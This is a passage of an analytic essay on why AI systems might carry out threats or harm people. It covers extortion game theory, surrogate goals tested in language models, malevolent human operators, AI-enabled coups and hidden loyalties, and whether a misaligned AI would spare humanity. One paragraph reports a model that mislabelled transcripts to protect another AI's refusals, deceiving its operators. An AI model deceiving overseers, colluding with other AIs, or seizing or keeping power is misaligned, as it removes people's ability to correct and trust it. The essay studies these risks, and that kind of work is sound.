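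But if both sides understand the situation, the target complies, so even a threatener committed to carrying out its threat has nobody to punish. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if there was another outcome that every agent involved would have preferred. The puzzle is why intelligent agents would ever end up in a costly conflict.

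One reason is private information. Suppose the threatener has locked itself in and will spend 5 on tormenting the protected beings if the target refuses. Targets can't distinguish it from the many threateners that are bluffing, so they put p at 0.1 and the expected loss from refusing at 20. The resource is worth 10 to four targets in five and 30 to the fifth, and the threatener can't tell which kind it faces. Four of them comply and the fifth refuses. If the resource is worth 10 to the threatener, it can expect

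0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

from making the threat. It gains on average, although it will have to torment the beings one time in five. A target that values the resource at 30 would like to say so and be left alone, but every other target has reason to tell the same story.

Mistaken beliefs can have the same result. If a target wrongly thinks there is only a 4 per cent chance that a committed threatener will carry out the threat, the target puts its expected loss at 8 and refuses.

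Commitments can also clash. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so both have a reason to do it first. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people who oversee them, could race to commit themselves to threats in the same way. Letting the systems inspect one another might help, since each could notice the other preparing a commitment. It might also make matters worse, because a system has more reason to commit itself if the other can see that it has done so.

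Even systems that can read each other's code can clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing.

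Each person might expect the other to submit a flexible program, which gives up its owner's favourite slot only if the other program never will. The best reply to a flexible program is one that never gives way. If both people reason this way, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting doesn't happen. Each program can read the other accurately, but both have already been written never to give way.

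### Spite as a commitment

A threatener that wants to punish refusals can make a credible threat without a program it can't switch off. Suppose that tormenting the protected beings lowers total welfare by 200 and uses 5 units of the threatener's goal. At w = 0, the threatener loses 5 by carrying out the threat. At w = −0.03, it values the harm at 6 and gains 1 overall. Malice this slight would not have made the paperclip machine in the first section give up a single unit of its goal to torment people, but it makes this threat credible to anyone who can see the malice.

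However, a threatener with this weight would also gain by tormenting the beings after the target had complied, so the target would have no reason to give in. Malice helps in extortion only if it is retributive, meaning that the threatener directs it at those who refuse.

People seem to have a taste for carrying out threats even at their own expense. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair offers, even when the game is played only once and refusing only loses them money. Clifton points out that this is equivalent to carrying out a threat after the other side has refused to give in, and that AI systems trained alongside other agents might pick up similar habits.

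Training could favour retributive systems without anyone intending it. Suppose developers make many systems compete for resources and keep copying those that collect the most. If the systems can recognise a retributive opponent, they will give in to it, and it will rarely have to punish them. It will then do better than an indifferent system whose threats nobody believes. If they can't recognise it, it wins no extra concessions and uses up resources on every punishment, so training should select against it. Retributive AI systems may be harder to recognise than retributive people, since they lack the visible signs of anger that evolution gave us.

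DiGiovanni thinks training might also select for a preference to harm others unconditionally, and cites game theory papers on this going back to 2000. This would need a different kind of contest, such as one in which a system survives by beating its rivals. The system then gains by giving up one point to make a rival lose two, whatever the rival has done.

Spite is a harder problem than a bluff or a misunderstanding, whether it comes from training or, as Omohundro allowed, from an agent deliberately adding it to its own goals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* argues that better commitments and more openness can prevent some kinds of conflict, but can't by themselves prevent those caused by conflict-prone preferences or clashing commitments.

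### Refusing to give in

The simplest defence is never to yield to threats. In Clifton's game, if the threatener knows that the target always gives in, it makes a threat and the target loses 5. If it knows that the target always refuses, it would lose 2 by making a threat, so it doesn't make one and the target loses nothing.

If a committed threatener makes a threat anyway, the target loses 10 by refusing and 5 by giving in. Causal decision theory recommends giving in, because that has the better consequences from this point on. But threateners can profit from threatening a target that follows this advice. Other decision theorists hold that an agent should follow the policy it would have been best to have, even when that policy turns out badly in the case at hand. On their view, the target should refuse, because its refusal is part of what the threatener was trying to predict.

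This argument assumes that threateners can predict the target's policy and respond to that prediction. Some may not, because they committed themselves before learning anything about the target, misjudged it, or enjoy punishing people. Suppose a share s of threateners will make the threat whatever the target's policy is, and will certainly carry it out if refused. A target that always refuses has an expected loss of s × d, and one that always gives in loses x. With x = 10 and d = 200, refusing is better only if s is below 5 per cent. With the wrecked machines (d = 15), refusing is better if s is below two thirds.

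A policy of refusing threats is riskiest against the most horrible ones, which are the ones a threatener would choose. The threatener can also adopt a stubborn policy of its own, such as threatening everyone regardless of how they respond, so the two sides still race to commit first, but at an earlier stage. And those who would suffer from the target's refusal often didn't choose the policy.

A system that refuses to give in to threats also has to recognize them. Threatening to torment somebody unless the target pays is clearly a threat, because the threatener would otherwise have no interest in tormenting them. Refusing to supply electricity to a customer who doesn't pay is ordinary trade. A system that ignored every penalty would be immune to extortion, but it also couldn't be governed through legal incentives, as Salib proposes for AI systems.

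### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

Tobias Baumann suggested another defence in 2017. The target adopts a surrogate goal, an added aversion to something harmless, so that opponents aim their threats at that instead of at what the target really values. Suppose the target assigns a value of −200 to the melting of certain blank metal plates, the same value it assigns to the torment of the beings it protects. It also ensures that melting the plates is slightly easier for the threatener than tormenting those beings.

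| Threat | Cost to the threatener | Target's aversion (d) | Expected loss from refusing (p = 0.1) | What happens if the threatener goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck machines | 5 | 15 | 1.5 | The target loses machines |
| Torment protected beings | 5 | 200 | 20 | The beings suffer |
| Melt the plates | 4.9 | 200 | 20 | The plates melt |

The threatener now prefers to threaten the plates. The target gives up the resource just as often as before, but if something goes wrong and the threatener carries out its threat, nobody suffers.

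Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out that a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, whereas a policy of refusing to give in does. The threatener therefore has no reason to resist the surrogate goal. The people who adopt it also don't have to work out who would have won the dispute. To buy off the threatener with a fixed sum, they would have to guess how much it could otherwise have extorted.

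The threatener must believe that the target will respond to threats against the plates. This is hard to establish if the target knows that the plates don't matter. It is easier if the target's owner delegates the bargaining to an AI agent with a built-in aversion to melted plates, and lets the threatener verify that aversion. The aversion must also apply only when someone threatens the plates. An agent that disvalued melted plates by 200 in all circumstances would spend a lot of money guarding them from scrap dealers.

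An AI has little reason to delete a surrogate goal, unlike the decoy that Yudkowsky considered as a protection against sign errors. If the AI deleted the goal, threats would again target the protected beings, which it cares about just as much.

Surrogate goals work poorly against malice because they rely on the threatener being indifferent to who gets hurt. A threatener with w = −0.03 would gain 1 by tormenting the beings and lose 4.9 by melting the plates, so it would still threaten the beings, and more credibly. Surrogate goals would therefore be less useful if competition makes systems spiteful.

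### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A successful model would give in to the second threat exactly as often as to the first.

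The researchers compared three methods: a prompt explaining surrogate goals, further training, and a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model first decides whether a situation contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then answers the rewritten version in a new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The new conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in, which would defeat the purpose of the surrogate goal.

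Further training and the three-step procedure both matched the ordinary responses closely and did far better than the prompt. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, while further training changed them by about 9 per cent. The procedure worked badly with GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

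In early trials, some models never gave in to threats. Even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. A surrogate goal adds nothing to a model that already gives in to pointless threats. The researchers had to write prompts that corrected both habits before they could test anything.

The models in the study, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also tested only the target, not whether an AI threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money. Each model could only give in or refuse. A real target might fight back, for example by running advertisements to counter the rumours, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

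### Agreements that can't make anyone worse off

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that guarantees such an improvement however the players would otherwise have played. That guarantee is useful when the players disagree about who would win. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, because each expects to do better without it.

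Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) work through such a change in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which is always worse for that player than swerving. They assume a rational player would never concede in the original game. The players agree in advance to choose "dare" or "swerve" only on paper, and then to act in the real game according to what they wrote.

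| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes in the real game. Player 1 gets a payoff of 8 and player 2 gets 0, and player 1 then gives 3 to player 2. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

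The agreement keeps some chance of a crash because if daring became safe, both players would dare more often, and one of them might end up worse off. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so every difference between payoffs is halved. When the other player dares, for instance, swerving is now better than daring by 5 instead of 10. The players therefore have the same reasons for each choice as before and should choose in the same way, and every result is at least as good for both as it was under the old payoffs.

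Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a version without crashes. The players sell an outsider a contract that pays out if both dare. When that happens, they swerve in reality and pay the outsider enough to leave each as badly off as the crash would have. The outsider pays for the contract in advance, so both players gain. In the threat example, this would replace torment with a payment. But the target would have to own something worth 200 to it, and the method assumes that nobody runs out of money.

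The researchers generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine moves per player and looked for safe improvements. Letting players pay each other substantially increased both the number of games that had one and the size of the gains. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because there was more money to argue about. Random games don't closely resemble extortion, though.

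More generally, if several safe improvements are available and each side prefers a different one, they can conflict over which to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. In the meeting game, each assistant keeps its stubborn program but adds an instruction to renegotiate if the two programs clash. The assistants can then settle on slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of nothing.

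They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by its own estimate if it is willing to renegotiate up to a guaranteed minimum. This minimum is the player's worst payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement. In the meeting game, it is 1 for each person.

In Clifton's threat game, the minimum would be −5 for the target and 0 for the threatener. Safe improvements would protect the target from the carried-out threat, which has a payoff of −10 for it, but the target could still end up as badly off as if it had given in.

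The proof requires that programs can read one another exactly and that each player is certain the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. A threatener might well punish a target for this if it suspected that the target would resist harder once a clash had become less dangerous.

### Would capable systems settle?

A sceptic can reply that systems clever enough to invent such schemes would never need to carry out a threat, because fighting wastes resources and two sides that agree on the likely result can divide the stakes accordingly. Clifton describes a way to avoid fighting even when the stakes can't be divided, which comes from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to each. If they instead give the territory to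 the winner of a simulated war that both trust, each can expect 50.

AI systems might be much better than governments at avoiding conflict, because they could show each other their code. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study how agents that are transparent to each other could overcome conflicts caused by private information. DiGiovanni also accepts that an AI would have an incentive to avoid a conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

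This seems a good reason to expect fewer carried-out threats between advanced systems than between people, but it doesn't show that there will be none. A system has to verify that the code it sees is the code its rival runs, and that the rival's machines will do what the code says. In Clifton's example, two robots must each press a button, and one can prove that its program chooses "cooperate" without proving that its finger will carry out that choice. A bargain may also break down later if one side becomes much stronger and no longer needs to keep it. And a threat can be rational to make even though it sometimes fails, as in the example where one target in five refused.

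The other sceptical reply is that one system would soon dominate the rest and, like Yudkowsky's original AI, have no need of blackmail. Clifton agrees that a single dominant actor would seem to make conflict less likely, but only once it has achieved dominance. Before then, rivals would have much to lose and little time to build trust. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that competitive pressure early in such a contest could make it risky to adopt technologies that help systems cooperate. A system might commit to carrying out a threat before it has a reliable way to inspect a rival's code, and the commitment could still be in force when inspection became possible.

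## What if the malice belongs to the people who direct the system?

An indifferent system may torment people to carry out a threat or because its owner tells it to. Suppose developers solve the control problem, so that a powerful AI reliably does what its operators want. In the formula G + w·H, the system then has no w of its own and ranks outcomes as its operator does. If the operator's w is negative, the system will look for ways to hurt people and give up other things to do it. Unlike AM, which was built as a weapon and turned against its builders, this system would do harm by following orders.

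*David Althaus's Shortform* calls the danger that people's own values pose "human misalignment". Technical progress on alignment doesn't remove this danger, and could increase it by giving a cruel operator a more reliable tool.

### What counts as malevolence

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) calls people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others to get what they want. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and need admiration. Psychopaths are callous, bold and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others too, so some psychologists think a general "dark factor" underlies all four.

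Malevolence in this sense is broader than malice. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring these traits, defines it as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it, which covers a negative w and a w of zero. Of the four traits, only sadism necessarily involves wanting harm for its own sake, and a psychopath who feels nothing for his victims is more like the paperclip machine than like AM.

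Some survey questions do separate the two. The essay reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries.

| Statement | Answer | Share | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree | 17% | Malice |
| I would take a punch if someone I disliked got two | Agree | 21% | Malice |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 12% | Indifference |
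| I find it hard to see someone suffering | Disagree | 11% | Indifference |

The first two statements describe accepting a loss in order to harm someone else, and willingness to do that is the test that separated the malicious machine from the indifferent one. Anyone who would really accept one punch to land two on an enemy has a w below −0.5 towards that enemy. But respondents lose nothing by ticking a box, and both statements let them think of somebody they already hate. The answers are better evidence that malice towards particular people is common than that many people want to hurt strangers.

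Estimates of how common clinical disorders are depend heavily on how researchers define them. A meta-analysis of 16 samples from Western countries put psychopathy at 4.5 per cent of adults, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.9. With a checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour, the figure was 1.2 per cent. Two analyses of the same large American survey put narcissistic personality disorder at 6.2 per cent and 1.0 per cent. The first required at least one symptom to cause problems in the person's life, and the second required every symptom to do so.

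These measures probably miss the most dangerous people. Althaus and Baumann worry most about someone who is cruel and manipulative but also patient, because impulsive psychopaths tend to end up in prison, where researchers study them. Someone with more self-control may never be assessed by a psychologist, and if he is, he can lie on the questionnaire.

### Do such people rise to power?

The meta-analysis found psychopathy in 12.9 per cent of people in certain professional groups, including managers and executives, which is nearly three times the general rate. However, running a department is very different from ruling a country. There are also reasons to expect malevolent people to seek power and get it. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people are often obsessed with fame or power, and where politics is violent, people who won't betray or murder their rivals are at a disadvantage.

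A moderate advantage in competing for posts can make malevolent people much more common among those who win them. If 2 of every 100 contenders for a post are malevolent, and each of those two is five times as likely to win as any of the other 98, the winner will be malevolent about 9 per cent of the time.

Althaus and Baumann's main historical cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture and imitating its victims. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said Hitler had the film shown repeatedly. Some of this testimony is weak, because Speer had his own reputation to protect and many historians distrust the biography that supplies the details about Mao.

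Althaus and Baumann acknowledge the more general problem that historians may notice cruelty more readily in a leader who has killed millions. Comparing leaders within one system helps a little. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. They also governed in calmer times, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to personality.

Contemporaries often failed to see the danger. Churchill remarked that "poor Chamberlain" had been wrong to trust Hitler, but said he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

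### Sadism, retribution and fanaticism

Regimes often torture people to extract confessions or to frighten everyone else. An operator who orders an AI to torture people for these reasons shows instrumental hostility, and has no reason to continue once the torture stops being useful. Sadism, retribution and ideological fanaticism can make suffering an end in itself, and these motives differ in who suffers and for how long.

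Sadists may be content with almost any victim. But according to *What is malevolence?*, experiments suggest they care that the victim really suffers and doesn't just look hurt. If so, a sadist with an obedient AI might not settle for convincing simulations that felt nothing.

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Their w is negative only towards the guilty, and most of them want the punishment to end at some point. This attitude is ordinary. In a 2021 German survey, about 12 per cent of respondents agreed that they take revenge when seriously wronged.

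Fanaticism can remove both limits. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay, describes fanatics as certain that they possess the truth, convinced that people are either good or evil, and willing to use any means. They may count everyone who disagrees with them as guilty and think no punishment long enough. Many act from sincere conviction rather than sadism. Malevolent people are generally selfish, but fanatics may even die for their cause, so they may sacrifice much more to make an enemy suffer.

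But a fanatic is not necessarily malicious. Someone who kills landowners because they stand in the way of a perfect society might leave them alone if they emigrated, whereas someone who hunts them down abroad to make them suffer probably values the suffering itself.

The essay includes a survey about eternal punishment that had 3,082 participants in six countries, 1,084 of whom met the inclusion criteria. The researchers classed people as concerning if they agreed that hell should be created, chose "forever" as a length of punishment and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. The share was 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreement that hell should be created correlated with sadism (0.25) and with answers to several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

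Few people who say this in an online survey would create a hell if they could. The researchers warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, and they had to exclude nearly two thirds of the sample. Still, the survey makes it harder to assume that only a few extremely cruel people would want one.

The essay also attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, and names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities. Its researchers made these classifications themselves and say they aren't historians. They also left out accidental famines and factory farming, and most of the slave trade falls before their starting date. Because the figures omit much of the harm from indifference, they can't show that hatred has done more. The researchers justify the choice by arguing that as technology gives people more control over the world,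 what powerful people want will matter more and accidents less.

### When the helpers are machines

A tyrant needs guards, clerks and soldiers to run a prison camp, and some of them may refuse, leak his plans or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. They worry that a leader could staff an army or a government with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could also build a hidden loyalty to itself into systems that others later rely on, or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself.

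If an order needs 100 helpers and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 37 per cent. If each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, it falls below 1 per cent. But if the helpers are 100 copies of one AI model that has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to such orders on principle, the chance that they all obey is about 99 per cent, because the copies share the same training and will nearly always decide alike.

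The example exaggerates how much protection human helpers provide. Regimes replace people who refuse, and Hitler and Stalin found plenty who complied. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, most volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. Still, rulers who rely on thousands of people have to keep them paid, frightened or convinced, which they wouldn't have to do if they needed only electricity and chips.

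AI could also make a cruel regime last. The fanaticism essay points out that internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Automated surveillance and propaganda would make resistance from inside even harder. If technology could also extend a dictator's life, or copy his mind into a computer, people could no longer wait for him to die. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin made immortal in this way, with an aligned AI and nobody left to restrain him.

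Foreign armies might not intervene either. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons deter outsiders. If distant settlements in space turn out to be easier to defend than to attack, a fanatical regime could hold a small part of the universe indefinitely, and even 1 per cent of the universe might contain more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a would-be dictator who relied on AI would have to trust it to seize power for him and couldn't easily use people to check on it, so a misaligned system could very easily keep the power for itself. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand the power over, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

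### Would today's models obey?

Models already help with some of a repressive state's work. Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, tested whether authoritarian states could use language models for propaganda campaigns aimed at other countries. They gave 17 models from eight providers requests based on more than 2,100 real operations, framed in four ways. Most models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made a false claim more harmful, while others complied but toned the claim down.

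*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, found that all 17 models it tested agreed substantially with authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires but expressed such views much less in realistic tasks. The three that stood out as most authoritarian came from the United States, the European Union and Russia, and models from authoritarian countries were no worse than others overall. The gap between questionnaires and tasks is a reason not to judge a model by its questionnaire answers, but it doesn't show whether the model would carry out an order.

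Writing propaganda is also far less cruel than running a torture chamber, and a model may help with propaganda because it doesn't recognise it. The experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled transcripts, apparently to protect another AI's refusals, is closer to a direct test of conscience. One would want that sort of stubbornness in a dictator's guards, but it also involved a model deceiving its operators, which safety researchers try to prevent.

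### Power, rivals and screening

One objection is that most rulers want power and have no interest in making people suffer. A commenter on the fanaticism essay gives the example of the Mongols, who killed enormous numbers of people to build an empire and didn't need to think their enemies evil. Its authors reply that a pure conqueror has no reason to torment anyone forever and would be open to a deal. This seems right, and it means cruel operators are probably much rarer than ruthless ones. But a ruler with w = 0 can still do terrible harm, as the Mongols did.

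Machines might also make weak malice matter more by making cruelty easier. Suppose a ruler has a w of −0.01 towards his enemies, and tormenting them would lower their welfare by 10. He values that at 0.1. If the guards and prisons set back his other goals by 1, he won't torment them. If machines reduce that setback to 0.05, he will, even though his dislike is no stronger.

Rivals and institutions limit such people, and fanatics have often defeated themselves. Nazi Germany drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom then worked for its enemies. Islamic State wasted fighters defending Dabiq, a town of no strategic value, because of a prophecy. According to the fanaticism essay, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan are the only authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's output, while liberal democracies produce roughly 75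 per cent and host the leading AI companies. But these disadvantages weaken fanatics slowly, and would help little if a fanatic first took over a leading company or government, or stole its models.

Althaus and Baumann would like tests of malevolence that candidates for very powerful positions can't cheat. They suggest interviewing former colleagues, and perhaps one day scanning brains for signs of pleasure at others' pain. They acknowledge that governments could use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

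Even a test used honestly would make many mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that a test correctly identifies 90 per cent of them and clears 95 per cent of the others. It flags 18 malevolent people and 49 innocent ones, so nearly three quarters of those it flags are innocent. A flag might justify a closer look at someone who wants to control a powerful AI, but it would be a terrible basis for punishment. Althaus and Baumann are even more wary of selecting embryos against these traits, which a regime could use to breed out rebellion, and they think it is too early to campaign for it publicly.

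### Obedience and refusal

If a system always obeys, its safety depends on whoever gives the orders. If it can refuse, people have to rely on its judgement, which may be wrong or rest on false information. A model that wrongly believes its operators are planning a massacre could obstruct a legitimate police investigation. A model that resists correction when it has good reasons can also resist when its reasons are bad.

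A possible compromise is a system that acts like a conscientious objector. It could refuse to take part, but it couldn't lie, sabotage the work, stop people from switching it off or use force to rescue the victims. People would lose some protection against a cruel ruler, but they would be safer if the system's own judgment was wrong. The Claude model that falsified labels went beyond these limits, even if its cause was good.

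However, a ruler who can retrain the system can remove its objections. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on small sets of examples made models behave worse or better, and a government with its own copy of a model would not need the developer's permission to do the same. What a model refuses also reflects the values of whoever trains it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests whether models' refusals follow the pattern of authoritarian censorship, including whether they extend to political criticism that does little to help people organise. A model that followed this pattern would refuse to help dissidents while still helping censors.

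So an AI system's refusal protects people only while the ruler can't rewrite the system alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI assistance with coups, inspections for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several parties so that no group has sole control. The commenter who brought up the Mongols would go further, arguing that the only real safeguard is to spread power widely, because nobody can guarantee that a powerful agent stays benevolent. The essay answers that parties of similar strength are more likely to fight costly wars. It also argues that spreading power widely would leave some of it with fanatics, whose threats are more believable than other people's.

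## What does each model predict about humanity's fate?

The two models predict different fates for humanity. A cruel ruler with an obedient AI, or a cruel machine, would have a use for living victims, whereas an indifferent machine would have no use for people once it could do without their work. The table compares five attitudes in a system that has already taken control and that nobody can stop.

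| Attitude to people | Do they survive? | In what condition? | For how long? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care (w well above zero) | Yes | Good, if the system understands what is good for them | As long as they wish | Their welfare is part of its goal |
| Slight care | Perhaps | Safe but powerless, possibly in shelters or as software | While it stays cheap | Sparing them may be cheap enough |
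| Exact indifference (w = 0) | No, unless they are useful or out of the way | Neglected | Until the system needs their land, air or sunlight | It gains nothing by sparing them |
| Slight malice | Perhaps a few | Miserable | While it stays cheap | Hurting them may be cheap enough |
| Strong malice (w well below zero) | Yes, against their will | Tormented | As long as the system can keep them alive | The dead can't suffer |

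The last row assumes that the machine values suffering. If it only wanted a world without people, it would kill them, and the result would look like the work of an indifferent machine. Ellison's AM killed billions of people and kept five to torture, which is a strange choice for a machine that values suffering, since it left very few people to suffer.

Whether a malicious machine kills people or keeps them alive to torment them also depends on how much their upkeep sets back its own goal. Suppose that killing a person lowers human welfare, H, by 40, one for each good year lost. Imprisoning and tormenting the person lowers H by the same 40, plus 5 for every year of torment, but each year of upkeep sets back the machine's own goal by 1. A machine with w = −1 values a year of torment at 5, so it keeps the prisoner alive as long as it can. A machine with w = −0.1 values the year at only 0.5,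 so it kills the person instead. If upkeep falls to 0.1, the second machine also keeps its prisoner alive. A slightly malicious machine can therefore act like an indifferent one while resources are scarce, then torment people as AM does once resources are plentiful.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would freeze Earth unless it left a gap for daylight. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, worked out how much of the sun's energy the AI would give up by leaving one. Seen from the sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. The share of sunlight that falls on it is

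πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to do it. He would have to want to.

Keeping people alive would take much less than Earth's full share of sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take at least a hundred times as much, because crops convert so little light into food, but that is still under a thousandth of Earth's share. A machine with the goal of keeping people alive could easily spare this much, but one with w = 0 would not.

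The estimate of 4.5 parts in ten billion also assumes that the gap in the collectors follows Earth around its orbit. A fixed gap would have to be a ring, which would let through about four parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light, nearly 100,000 times as much. The machine could avoid losing most of that light by moving the collectors aside as Earth passed, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as people needed daylight.

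An AI with modest wants might never build collectors around the sun. Yudkowsky replied that if OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. An unambitious system's indifference would then protect people only until somebody built an ambitious one. That seems right as long as companies are free to keep building new systems.

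### Would a little concern be enough?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes AI takeover seriously, and puts the chance that it would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. But in an online exchange with Nate Soares, he objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about people that it would rather use their atoms. He cited how humans treat weaker creatures as evidence. People kill cows because they gain from it, but they wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small gain. He thought humanity would collectively devote far more than a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want.

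If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI that devoted a millionth to them would be giving ample. Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI's concern for people would be below one trillionth. That is a million times less than the concern he saw in humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and he found such confidence hard to justify.

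He also argued that a mind with many separate motives has many chances to acquire a kind one. If a mind has 1,000 independent motives, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being concern for weaker creatures, the chance that at least one of them is such concern is about 63 per cent. Training would put almost no pressure on such a slight motive, because acting on it takes so few resources.

Yudkowsky explained human kindness as the result of many accidents of history. People needed to trade favours, for instance, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes kindness look less unusual, since other minds will have lists of their own. Language models, for example, learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward them for behaving kindly. But he found one counterargument compelling, which is that developers keep training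 an AI as it becomes cleverer, whereas evolution shaped human motives while people were not very clever. If kindness often lowered the AI's score, training would eventually remove it.

Soares doubted that such concern would arise, but much of his reply discussed what form it would take. He accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences. An AI that simply granted wishes might leave only the most careful people alive and well. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether to let the baby grow up.

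An AI's slight concern for humans can also fail to protect them if the AI prefers something similar to them. Soares said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become creatures that understood friendship. He suspected that people who met a young alien species would likewise improve it according to their own ideas.

Christiano answered that when ordinary people try to help somebody and find that the person hates the help, they try something else. An AI doesn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to die. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and warp them to suit its tastes instead of killing them.

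Christiano makes the stronger argument about survival, because letting people live is much easier to achieve than giving them a good future. Soares's worry about how those people would live is harder to answer. In *but why would the ai kill us*, he pointed out that horses still exist, even though cars replaced them, because some people enjoy having them. The United States had about 26.5 million horses around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023. Their owners decide how many there are, which breeds continue and how they live.

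### A share of the universe or a fixed price

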